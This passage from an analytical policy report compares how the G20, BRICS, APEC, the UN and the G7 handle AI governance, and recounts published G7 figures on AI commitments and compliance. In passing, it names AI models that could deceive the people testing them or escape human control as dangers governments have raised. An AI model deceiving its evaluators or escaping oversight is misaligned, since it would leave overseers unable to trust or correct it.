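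The G20 took its first agreed text on AI from the OECD, whose members had adopted a recommendation on AI in May 2019. G20 ministers meeting in Japan adopted the recommendation's principles a month later, and G20 leaders welcomed them at Osaka. The five principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. China, India and Russia do not belong to the OECD, so they accepted principles that a group of mostly rich democracies had written.

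The safety principle states in general terms that AI systems should work properly throughout their lives and not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm, but the G20's version still has the 2019 wording.

At New Delhi in September 2023, the G20 leaders promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulating AI that would maximise the benefits and take the risks into account. They also listed safety, human oversight, bias and privacy among the matters that governments must address. All the G7's members accepted this text seven weeks before they published the Hiroshima code, which warned about biological weapons and self-replicating models. The same governments therefore endorsed two quite different texts within weeks, and the G20 had used growth-leaning language about AI well before Donald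 Trump returned to office.

The G20's 2024 Rio de Janeiro declaration kept the balance of benefits and risks but gave more attention to workers and to gaps between countries. The leaders also recognised a role for the United Nations in cooperation on AI. Four emerging economies held the G20 presidency in succession: Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The G20 Agenda Is Shifting from the Global South to America First* (2025) describes how they used the presidency to set an agenda unprecedented in the group.

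### Johannesburg without the United States

The theme of South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency was "Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability". The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said this was code for climate change and for diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Devex's *What does the United States G20 presidency mean for the world*. The United States did not attend the summit.

The other members adopted a declaration anyway. Kirton counts five commitments on AI among its 195, and calls most of the five unambitious and focused on Africa. Five is very few for a host whose president had just named AI as a threat to equality. American resistance can't fully explain this, since the United States did not attend. AI probably competed with subjects that matter more to poorer countries' budgets, such as debt and the cost of changing energy systems.

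Analysts disagree about how much the declaration mattered. *The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), argues that its adoption showed that a state cannot veto the G20's work by staying away. Chatham House's *How the US could leverage its G20 presidency* (2025) argues that the declaration "landed with minimal effect" because the Americans were absent. Both can be right, since the members showed that they could agree without the United States, but an AI promise made without the country that has most of the leading developers will do little to change how those developers behave.

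### The American presidency and the Carolina Principles

The United States took over the G20 presidency in December 2025 and did not invite South Africa to take part. According to the Stimson Center's *G20 2026*, the US priorities were prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens", affordable energy, and "pioneering new technologies and innovations".

AI came up mainly at a meeting of innovation ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The guests included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk appeared on video.

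In their statement, the G20 (2026) ministers partly met the American request. They called on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, but left room for members to take part in international discussions. They neither created an institution nor ruled one out. Other members seem to have asked for the allowance for discussions, though no record shows who did.

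"Sovereignty" is convenient in such a text because governments use the word for different purposes. The Trump administration uses it to argue against international control of AI. China and other BRICS members use it to mean the right to run their own digital space. For Mark Carney, it included secure access to foreign models. All of them could accept a sentence that left each government to make its own policy.

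The ministers also agreed on a longer document, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). It contains 24 aims, arranged by the stages through which a technology passes: research, then testing and sale, then general use. In the first two stages, governments would fund basic research, simplify grants, and let companies try out products in "regulatory sandboxes", where a supervisor suspends some rules for a limited trial. The aims that matter most for AI safety concern the last stage:

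- **Existing rules first.** A government should apply the rules it already has for each sector, so that a medical regulator, for example, would deal with medical AI.
- **New rules only for gaps.** New regulation should deal with "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address".
- **The cost of waiting.** Regulators should consider the "opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", meaning the benefits that people miss while a product is held up.

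The agreed wording is milder than a Jiji Press report that the ministers had asked countries not to introduce rules that would hinder innovation. No existing agency is responsible for a model that might escape human control, so a government could cite the aim on gaps in favour of a law on frontier AI. But the ministers also told regulators to consider the harm caused by delay, which weighs against such a law. They wrote nothing equally explicit about the harm caused by releasing a product too early, although they did want adoption to be "trustworthy, secure, and timely".

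The principles reflect a disagreement about whether AI is special. Gökkoyun (2026) reports in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* that Michael Kratsios, who hosted the meeting with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, said policymakers need not treat each emerging technology as the first problem of its kind. The ministers wrote that governments "repeatedly confront common policy considerations" as technologies develop. Natorski shows that most international texts on AI instead present it as the start of a new era in which old solutions no longer work, a belief that justifies new rules and institutions. Anyone who accepts Kratsios's premise has much less reason to want a world body for AI.

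The premise holds for many uses of AI. A program that sorts job applications, for example, raises questions about discrimination that courts have handled for decades. The premise is weakest for the dangers that governments named at Bletchley Park, because no earlier technology could deceive the people testing it.

### Who benefits in the Chapel Hill text

The ministers still wrote about sharing AI's benefits, using the phrase "all our peoples" more than ten times in their main statement, but they wrote mostly about sharing them within each country, through training, better public services and good jobs. They said little about the gap between countries, mentioning "different levels of development" once and encouraging support for developing countries on intellectual property law. In the Carolina Principles, they promised to promote capacity building and technology partnerships, both voluntary.

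The previous year, under South Africa's presidency, the G20 research ministers had tied their work to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and wanted stronger research capabilities "especially in developing countries". The Chapel Hill ministers did not mention the goals. Devex had reported that analysts expected gender and climate to disappear from G20 texts under the American presidency, and neither word appears in either Chapel Hill document.

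The ministers encouraged all members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models", which is surprising given who hosted the meeting. Less than three months earlier, Lutnick's department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two of its models, and the G7 leaders had written nothing about access at Évian. Other governments can quote this wording to Washington. It also suits the United States, whose companies want to sell their models abroad, and the word "secure" could be used to justify another suspension.

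The ministers said little about risk. They spoke of "protecting our peoples from risks" without naming one that AI creates, and the word "safety" appears only in a passage about comparing product data between trading partners. They expected market competition, alongside standards, to help produce trustworthy models, and wrote that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Consumers can judge whether a chatbot is useful but not whether it would help a stranger make a weapon. In the same week, according to Stan, the chair of the Financial Stability Board told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

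### How much the consensus means

Lutnick called the result a "historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). In the statement, the ministers described themselves more carefully, as "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". That wording may have been a way round South Africa's exclusion.

China took part and agreed, but its delegate, vice commerce minister Jiang Chenghua, used the meeting to set out a different programme, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for setting AI standards, and described open-source AI as a way to narrow the divide between rich and poor countries. He also cited Xi Jinping's call that year for a global framework based on broad consensus. Nine days after the meeting, a Chinese state portal published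 a commentary by 申 (2026), *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算*, whose title means "The 'Carolina Principles' hide America's selfish calculations".

China does object to texts that would require concessions from it. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a statement by G20 finance ministers, because of the language on trade imbalances and debt. Its agreement on innovation therefore suggests that the innovation text required no concessions. Kratsios said openly that adopting the principles would not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators.

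### What is known about Miami

The leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a resort that President Trump's family owns. Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reports that local experts think AI may be a major topic. The sherpas discussed a draft declaration at their third meeting, in Washington in early October, according to Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026). Any passage on AI would most likely draw on the ministers' statement from Chapel Hill.

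A long Miami declaration seems unlikely. The Stimson Center expected finance officials to do most of the year's work, with the leaders' summit as a "symbolic capstone". In July, sources told Patrick (2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*) that the Americans had stripped the agenda of substance and saw the summit mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. On the other hand, the Chapel Hill ministers met before the worldwide alarm about AI later in September. Any mention of AI's dangers in the Miami declaration would be a change from the American text of three months earlier.

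### BRICS and China's proposals

BRICS leaders issued a separate statement on the global governance of AI at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. They described AI as an opportunity for development and called for governance, centred on the United Nations, that would reduce risks and meet the needs of all countries, including poorer ones. They also defended each country's right to make its own digital rules, and asked for fair access to technology and help in building skills and infrastructure.

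The main difference from the Hiroshima code is the audience. G7 members told companies how to handle dangerous models, while BRICS leaders addressed other governments and were concerned first with who writes the rules. This is partly because few BRICS members apart from China have companies that could build a frontier model, so a code for developers would give most of them little to do.

Three weeks after the BRICS summit, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists the proposal among China's contributions and argues for a global system centred on the UN. The report comes from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, and people from Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies contributed to it.

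China's two aims are hard to reconcile. A separate organisation in Shanghai could support the UN's work, for instance by training officials from poorer countries, or it could become a rival that China can influence more easily. American plans for a coalition of democracies, which would also offer members access and standards, raise the same question. Governments in Africa or South-East Asia may well prefer to join both the Shanghai organisation and the American coalition.

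Chinese officials do discuss severe risk. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh note that China's frameworks address the loss of control over AI, and China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Their report also criticizes some countries for using export controls to gain a strategic advantage, and argues that this makes others less willing to cooperate on safety. The argument is self-interested, since China is the main target of those controls. But the obstacle is real, because a country denied the best chips has reason to suspect the motives of anyone who proposes limits on AI.

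### APEC: the United States and China in one text

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, including the United States, China, Japan, Canada and Russia. It decides by consensus, and its texts are not binding. Its leaders adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 at their 2025 meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. The initiative covers innovation, skills and infrastructure.

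China was the next host. The leaders adopted a further text in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in the city that day, the first time the three had sat down together. Jamaica Gleaner's *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi, and Putin* (2026) said the three governments' accounts of the meeting reflected "more symbolism than substance".

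The Shenzhen statement's title resembles that of the G7's AI for Prosperity, but adds jobs. The United States and China compete in almost every area of AI, yet both are willing to endorse the idea that technology should bring employment and growth. Rivals can easily agree on prosperity because each can pursue it alone, whereas an agreement to limit a dangerous model would require each to trust the other or check what it was doing.

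### The United Nations: two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States introduced the first, in March, on "seizing the opportunities" of safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China introduced the second, in July, on helping countries build the capacity to use AI. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions.

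The American resolution covers only civilian AI and describes the dangers cautiously. As Natorski quotes it, the improper or malicious design and use of AI systems "could pose potential risks and challenges", a phrase broad enough to cover both a biased hiring program and an attack on a power station. Four months earlier, at Bletchley, many of the same governments had written of "catastrophic" harm.

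In September 2024 the member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. In it, they promised to create two bodies for AI, and in August 2025 the Assembly settled how each would work:

- **The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, but do not tell governments what to do.
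- **The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. It first met in July 2026.

The panel resembles Yoshua Bengio's group, which has written the International AI Safety Report since the Bletchley summit, but the panel has a wider subject and the General Assembly appoints its members. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American objection would have prevented the panel in the G7, but the Assembly could proceed without American support. However, the panel has no right to demand information from American companies, and the US government does not want to help it.

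Funding is a further difficulty, because poorer countries need computers, data and trained people before they can use AI widely. The Secretary-General's report to the Assembly on this subject was about "voluntary financing options". A voluntary fund depends on the same rich governments that have promised in G7 texts to help developing countries, mostly through existing programmes.

### The Security Council and the call for a framework within a year

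The Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, during the weeks of alarm that also led Canada to propose its stability board. The Council has only fifteen members, but its decisions can bind every country in the UN, so in theory it could impose a rule on frontier AI faster than any other forum. However, any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom) can veto a decision. The Council could therefore impose such a rule only if the United States and China both wanted it, in which case they could probably agree on it directly.

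On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call was almost the reverse of what the United States had asked of the G20 in September, and it differed from the UN's earlier texts, which put development first and left oversight to each country. A Secretary-General can do this without any government's approval, so the call is evidence of his own view and of the change in public mood, much like a chair's statement in the G7. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to hold governments to the deadline.

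### Severe risk in large and small groups

How strongly a forum warns about AI seems to depend more on the meeting's host and purpose than on the number of members. Among the larger groups, the Chapel Hill ministers named no danger at all and the General Assembly named only vague ones. But 28 countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia, accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley, and most of them signed a still more detailed list in Seoul. The seven members of the G7 mentioned no such danger at Kananaskis.

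Forums with wider membership reliably add other subjects. Texts from BRICS, the UN and the New Delhi AI summit cover access to technology, training, languages and national sovereignty, regardless of who drafted them. "Risk" also takes on a second meaning. For Ramaphosa and his co-authors, the risk was that AI would make the world more unequal, which could harm a country even if every model worked as its developer intended.

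Figures about risk need care for the same reason. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024, according to data from an OECD monitor. Much of that rise could come from wider use of AI and more news coverage. More than 60 per cent of the incidents concerned security and robustness, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. The incidents are a good argument for international cooperation on everyday harms, but they are little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

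### A universal body or a small one

| Forum | Members | United States and China | What it takes to adopt a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries and the EU | United States only | Consensus |
| BRICS | 10 countries | China only | Consensus |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Normally consensus |
| APEC | 21 economies | Both | Consensus |
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Both | A vote, if members cannot agree |
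| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Both | Nine votes and no veto |

One argument for a universal body is that AI crosses borders. A model built in California can put a clerk in Nairobi out of work or help a criminal attack a hospital in Manila, and neither Kenya nor the Philippines has a seat in the G7. Another is that people are more likely to follow rules they helped write. Kirton reports that this is why the UN and its telecommunications agency claim to represent all the world's countries and peoples.

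Kirton draws the opposite conclusion. After Johannesburg's five commitments, he argued that AI governance "at the highest level" depends on the G7 and on Canada's leadership there. He was writing for a meeting about G7 cooperation on AI, and the number of promises is a poor measure of their value. But the G7 does move faster. Its members published the Hiroshima code a little over five months after they started. The UN took about 22 months to go from promising a dialogue in the Global Digital Compact to holding the first meeting, which was for discussion only.

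Size only partly explains the difference. According to Kratsios, a G20 working group that included China and Russia finished the Carolina Principles within a few months. It could work quickly because the principles leave every government free to do as it likes. At the New Delhi AI summit, 90 countries backed a text that was just as undemanding. A large forum is slow when it tries to create a new body, as the UN did with its panel.

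A large forum is not automatically more legitimate either. The G20's members represent most of the world's people, but its current host has excluded South Africa, a founding member and the only African country with its own seat. SAIIA warns that this sets a precedent for future presidencies. A host that can exclude a critic will reach consensus more easily, but that consensus will deserve less respect.

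Some governments have tried to combine the two approaches. Japan let a small group write the Hiroshima code and then invited others to endorse it through the Friends Group. This was quick and spread the code widely, but the newcomers could only accept a finished text, as China and India did with the OECD's principles in 2019. The UN reverses this order by first giving everyone a voice in choosing the scientists and setting the questions. Smaller groups of willing countries can then act on the answers.

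For development, the second method is better, because poorer countries know what they lack, and a plan for sharing AI made without them will probably not provide it. For severe risk, the case for starting with a small group is stronger, because testing a frontier model takes rare skills and the developer's cooperation, and few governments have either. A small group without China can still test American models and publish its methods, but it cannot set limits that Chinese developers will observe. The UN cannot set limits for American developers as long as Washington refuses international oversight.

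## Measuring how much a statement speaks of opportunity or of risk

In December 2025 Kirton counted the AI commitments that dealt with risks in Canada's two AI statements. The count was 21 of 24 from Charlevoix (88 per cent) and 8 of 47 from Kananaskis (17 per cent). These figures depend on what counts as a commitment and what counts as a risk. The G7 Research Group has published detailed rules for identifying commitments, but Kirton's paper gives no rule for identifying risks.

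### How a summit text becomes a count

The rules for commitments are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the University of Toronto. A coder goes through four steps:

1. **Find the promises.** A commitment must be distinct, precise enough to measure, politically binding, about the future, and about what the members themselves will do. "Will", "commit" and "intend to" normally qualify. "Welcome" and "urge" do not, and "encourage", "promote" and "support" depend on the context.
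2. **Split them.** If leaders pledge to import less energy through conservation and through new energy sources, they have made two commitments, because each method is a separate action.
3. **Give each one a subject,** such as trade, health or the digital economy.
4. **Mark other features.** In the AI lists, Kirton notes which commitments concern gender equality, the environment, security or risk.

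Splitting a sentence into commitments takes judgement, and the count can depend as much on grammar as on content. The word "and" usually divides a sentence into two commitments, unless the parts are very similar. At Charlevoix, the leaders promised in one sentence to involve women, underrepresented populations and marginalized individuals in developing AI, and the coders counted three commitments. They counted only one in another sentence, a request that industry address accountability, liability, security, safety, bias and misuse while it invests in AI.

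The table gives Kirton's AI counts beside the totals for all subjects from Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit’s Strong Performance*.

| Summit | AI commitments | All commitments | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 24 | 315 | 8% |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 71 | 1% |
| United States 2020 | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 429 | Under 1% |
| Elmau 2022 | 0 | 545 | 0% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 6 | 698 | 1% |
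| Apulia 2024 | 25 | 469 | 5% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 47 | 150 | 31% |

The number of AI commitments nearly doubled between the Apulia and Kananaskis summits, but their share of all commitments rose about sixfold because Canada replaced the long communiqué with a few short statements. The share therefore partly reflects the format Carney chose.

The figure for 2023 is also misleading because the six commitments include none of the eleven actions in the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the leaders published in October, five months after their summit. A count of summit texts also leaves out commitments by ministers, who made 31 on AI at a single meeting in Italy in March 2024, more than the leaders made at Apulia.

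### How firm the totals are

Kirton's table gives 70 commitments for 2025 rather than 47 because it also counts 21 on quantum technology and two from the chair's summary, one on AI and one on quantum. Kirton uses the larger number when stating that Canada's two summits produced three quarters of all G7 summit commitments on AI and quantum. For AI alone, the share is a little over two thirds.

The commitment counts also contain small inconsistencies. Kirton writes of 47 AI commitments at Kananaskis and, in the next sentence, of "eight of the 49". The published list has 48 numbered entries. For Charlevoix, Kirton reports 24 commitments but lists 23, the number also given in Scott's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* (2026). Kirton's paper gives the Kananaskis total on all subjects as 148 or 149 in different places, while Goheen and van Nieuwstadt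 (2026), also of the G7 Research Group, give 150.

None of this changes the percentages much. Eight commitments are 17 per cent of 47 or 48, and 16 per cent of 49. Recounting the same texts can make a larger difference. The day after the Évian summit, Kirton counted 182 commitments, including 13 on cancer and 21 in the growth statement. Six weeks later the total was 172, with 18 on cancer and 16 in the growth statement. A difference of a few commitments between two summits is therefore too small to be meaningful.

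### Recounting Charlevoix with a stated rule

The larger problem is the label "risk". For Kananaskis, Kirton marks the eight entries that recognise a risk, so readers can check them. For Charlevoix, readers have only a total of 21, with no entries marked. Since the list has 23 entries, nearly all of them must have counted as risk, even most of those on training and including women.

*The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), which studies what companies disclose about AI in their annual reports, includes a written rule for its coders that "Opportunity/adoption language alone is NOT risk". A sentence saying that rapid adoption creates skills gaps does count as risk, because it presents AI as the source of a problem.

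One could test Kirton's comparison with a similar rule that counts an entry only if its own words name a harm that AI might cause or a safeguard against such harm. Safeguards include privacy protection, cybersecurity, safety research, transparency, accountability, human oversight, codes of conduct and respect for people's rights. An entry does not count if it only mentions training or wider participation, uses the word "trust", or puts an adjective such as "secure" or "responsible" in front of "AI".

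| Subject of the Charlevoix entries | Entries | Entries that meet the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 6 | 6 |
| Safety, security, bias and human oversight | 6 | 6 |
| Skills and jobs | 4 | 0 |
| Participation of women and other groups | 3 | 0 |
| Public trust | 2 | 0 |
| Use of AI by businesses | 1 | 0 |
| Support for unpaid caregivers | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **23** | **12** |

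Twelve of 23 is 52 per cent, well below the published 88 per cent. How the coders split sentences makes little difference, since six of the twelve numbered items in the original text (50 per cent) meet the rule.

Some of these decisions are debatable. One of the privacy entries is really a promise about open markets and qualifies only because the leaders added "while respecting applicable frameworks for privacy". Conversely, three of the entries on skills and jobs mention people "at risk of being left" out or behind, and a fourth refers back to them. A reader who regards unemployment as a major danger of AI could reasonably include all four. *The AI Risk Observatory* handles such cases by recording a vague connection to risk as a weak signal instead of forcing a yes-or-no choice.

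### The same rule at Kananaskis

At Kananaskis, seven of the 48 entries meet the rule, or 15 per cent:

- Two contain the same sentence about AI that "mitigates negative externalities", once in the statement and once in its annex.
- One promises to respect human rights and privacy when governments use AI.
- Two concern intellectual property, and one of these also covers personal data.
- One seeks to reduce the externalities of AI's energy use.
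- One promises to raise awareness of the reporting system for the Hiroshima code.

Kirton's eight differ slightly. They include three entries that only describe AI or its use with words such as "safe", "secure" or "responsible", and they leave out the separate entry on intellectual property and the one on the Hiroshima reporting system.

That last omission matters because the code is the G7's main text on dangerous AI. Five entries from Kananaskis draw on the Hiroshima process to build trust or help firms use AI, and Kirton marks only one of them as recognising a risk. Only one qualifies under the stated rule too, the entry that names the code. If all five count, the total rises to 11 of 48, or 23 per cent. That count is generous, since the leaders mostly used the Hiroshima process to reassure small firms' customers.

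The annex also repeats the main statement's promises on externalities, an adoption blueprint, the Hiroshima outcomes and, twice, exchanges of skilled staff. Without these five repeats, six of the remaining 43 entries, or 14 per cent, meet the rule, so repetition inflates the number of commitments but hardly affects the balance between opportunity and risk.

Kirton also lists the 25 commitments from Apulia in 2024 but gives no figure for how many concern risk. Ten of them meet the rule, including the promises to take a "risk-based approach" and to coordinate the members' AI institutes.

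| Method | Charlevoix 2018 | Apulia 2024 | Kananaskis 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirton's published figures | 21 of 24 (88%) | None given | 8 of 47 (17%) |
| Names a harm or a safeguard | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| The same, with all five Hiroshima entries | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 11 of 48 (23%) |

The change is still in the same direction, but the gap between the two Canadian summits shrinks from about 70 percentage points to less than 40. With all the Hiroshima entries included, the gap is just under 30 points. Also counting two Kananaskis entries on AI's energy demand and two that only call AI "safe" or "secure" raises that summit's share to 31 per cent, still well below the strict figure for Charlevoix.

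Kirton is right that the emphasis moved away from risk, but the published figures make Charlevoix look far more cautious than it was. About half of its promises concerned harm or protection, and the rest concerned skills, inclusion, trust and business. Kirton must have counted most of the 2018 promises on skills and inclusion as risk, whereas the Kananaskis promise to bring more girls and women into AI is marked only for gender.

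About two thirds of the fall came in the year between Apulia and Kananaskis, which fits the arrival of new governments in Ottawa and Washington better than a gradual loss of interest. But this result comes from applying one rule once, and the usual check is for two people to code the list separately and compare their answers. They would probably disagree about several entries.

### What the percentages miss

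The rule counts all harms equally. Half of the twelve qualifying entries from Charlevoix are about privacy. If an entry had to mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, both Canadian summits would score zero. The fall from 52 to 15 per cent therefore measures a loss of interest in everyday safeguards, not in AI safety as the term was used at Bletchley Park.

Counting entries also loses their order and emphasis. The first five Charlevoix entries are all safeguards, so they all count as risk. But the leaders presented them as ways to promote AI and its commercial adoption, an aim that has no entry of its own.

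Each commitment adds one to the total, however precise it is and however much money it involves. "We will power AI now and into the future" is one commitment from Kananaskis, and so is the instruction to ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year, although only the second has a deadline and a product that anyone can look for. A promise to "sustain investments" in adoption programmes would count once whether the sum were a million dollars or a billion.

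The Global Governance Program recognises that commitments are unequal, and the 2026 manual proposes sorting them by ambition. A commitment counts as ambitious if its verb means doing more than before, such as "promote", "adopt" or "build", but not if the verb is "continue", "sustain" or "support". This method is quick and easy to repeat, but it can give odd results. It would rank Charlevoix's vague promise to "promote" AI in companies above the Kananaskis promise to sustain investment, although only the latter involves spending.

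Ranking the summits by length gives yet another order. Scott counts the words that leaders devoted to AI, quantum and other digital subjects. They wrote 3,927 at Hiroshima in 2023 and 2,157 at Kananaskis in 2025, but the share of everything they wrote rose from 13 to 43 per cent.

### The Évian passage

In the AI passage of the 2026 growth statement, the leaders make three requests: one to finance ministers and central bankers, one to the G7's cyber experts and one to cybersecurity agencies. The first meets the rule because the leaders ask for discussion of "potential risks" from AI. They mention "emerging opportunities" first and name no particular risk, but the equally vague "negative externalities" counted for Kananaskis.

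The other two requests mention no harm, but they ask cyber specialists to cooperate. Since "investing in cybersecurity" counted as a safeguard for Charlevoix, they should count here too. That makes three out of three, or one out of three if only explicit mentions of danger count. A percentage would be meaningless with so few entries. The passage does show that the leaders were again connecting AI with risk, though without promising much.

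The published figures don't list this passage under AI. Kirton reports that the only AI commitments the leaders made at Évian were ten on children's safety online, and puts all 16 commitments from the growth statement under macroeconomics. Bitter, writing for the same research group two weeks earlier, says the leaders "unanimously agreed" the request to the cyber experts. The two accounts could both be correct if the coders gave each commitment only one subject and filed the AI requests under the economy. Requests to ministers can count as AI commitments, since Kirton's list includes the 2023 instruction to set up the Hiroshima process.

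Anyone who looked only at the AI figures would conclude that the leaders had ignored the subject five days after the American order against Anthropic.

### Studies of larger collections

The simplest alternative to counting promises is a word search, such as the one Singh and colleagues ran for "safety" in the AI summit declarations. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, also compares the declarations but notes that the New Delhi text still includes the phrase "potential security aspects remain important", which a search for "safety" would miss. Such a search would also count uses of the word unrelated to AI, such as the one in the G20's Chapel Hill statement.

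*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), by researchers at the University of Cambridge, examines themes in much larger collections. It covers 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 71 from the G20, 72 from APEC, 85 from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and 99 from the African Union. A large language model did the initial coding. The researchers then checked the quotations by hand, developed the themes themselves and mapped the connections between them.

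They found that all four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, which include the digital economy, skills, work, gender equality and climate, but not safety. This supports the view that forums with wider membership approach AI mainly through development, though a document about work or skills can still discuss harm. A list of themes shows what a text is about, but not whether its authors were hopeful or worried.

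A separate article on the G20 documents, *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025), reports that they never use the language of competition, race or rivalry in connection with AI. Every presidency from China's in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024 wrote about cooperation instead. Turobov sees this as a deliberate effort to keep AI apart from other disputes. A simpler explanation is that the United States and China both had to accept the wording, and neither would have signed a text that described the other as a rival. The finding is good evidence of what the G20 can publish, but readers can infer little from it about how members behave. Turobov also finds that the documents hardly discuss who owns AI systems or who profits from them.

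*Moving beyond competition* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2026), by the same team, identifies three phases in how the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD wrote about AI. The team used ChatGPT to help code 714 documents. From 2016 to 2018 the organisations were optimistic about the technology. From 2019 to 2021 they wrote more about trust and ethics, and from 2022 they tried to balance innovation with governance. The OECD supplied just over half of the documents, so its concerns may dominate the pattern. The collection also ends in March 2024, before the turn towards growth at Kananaskis.

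Text mining can compare how strongly promises are worded as well as what they cover. Olsen, Zusman and colleagues (2023) applied it to two decades of G7 and G20 environmental documents and found that the G7's language was generally stronger. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for AI, and the result might well depend on the year.

Like Kirton's percentages, most of these methods use a single measure, which can't show whether a text is strong on both opportunity and risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of AI policy in African countries, avoids this by scoring each government on three separate scales: whether its overall tone is enthusiastic, practical or cautious, how strongly it presents AI as a source of economic change, and how prominent safety and risk are. On such scales, Charlevoix would score fairly high for both development and everyday safeguards,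 while Kananaskis would score high for development and low for risk.

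## What governments and companies do after the statements

Kirton gives G7 members an average compliance score of 92 per cent for their promises on AI, compared with 78 per cent for all subjects since the summits began. Kirton concludes that what the leaders promise together, "their governments then do back home". But the AI average comes from only four promises, none of which required a government to make any AI system safer.

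### How a promise gets its score

Volunteer analysts at the G7 Research Group usually choose 20 promises from each summit and search public documents and news reports for what each member did about them in the following year. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives a member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise.

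The group then averages the scores of the seven countries and the EU and converts the result into a percentage. An average of +1 becomes 100 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and −1 becomes zero, so a promise gets 50 per cent even if every government has only started work on it. On the Kananaskis promise to keep investing in AI for small firms, for example, six members got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0. The average is +0.75, or 88 per cent.

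The analysts also set a rule for how much action was enough. At Apulia in 2024, the leaders promised to try to ensure that AI promotes inclusion and equal opportunities at work. In the *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, Rudolph and MacKellar (2025) gave full marks to any member that took at least four "strong actions" in eleven months. Funding research on how AI will change work could count as one, as could adding AI to school lessons. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion would have received −1. Because the rule measured activity, a government could have earned full marks even if access to good jobs became less equal.

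### What the 92 per cent covers

Kirton's average uses the first four scores in this table. The other five come from the reports on the Apulia and Kananaskis summits, and are for promises that Kirton also classes as AI promises.

| Summit | What the members promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | To promote training and reskilling programmes | 75% |
| Biarritz 2019 | To keep exploring ways to share research and bring AI initiatives together | 100% |
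| Cornwall 2021 | To aim to rally partners around a "human centric" approach | 94% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | To have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| Apulia 2024 | To work for inclusive and equal opportunities when AI is used at work | 94% |
| Apulia 2024 | To work towards closing digital divides | 94% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | To work with poorer countries to close digital divides | 94% |
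| Kananaskis 2025 | To sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | To adopt AI for energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

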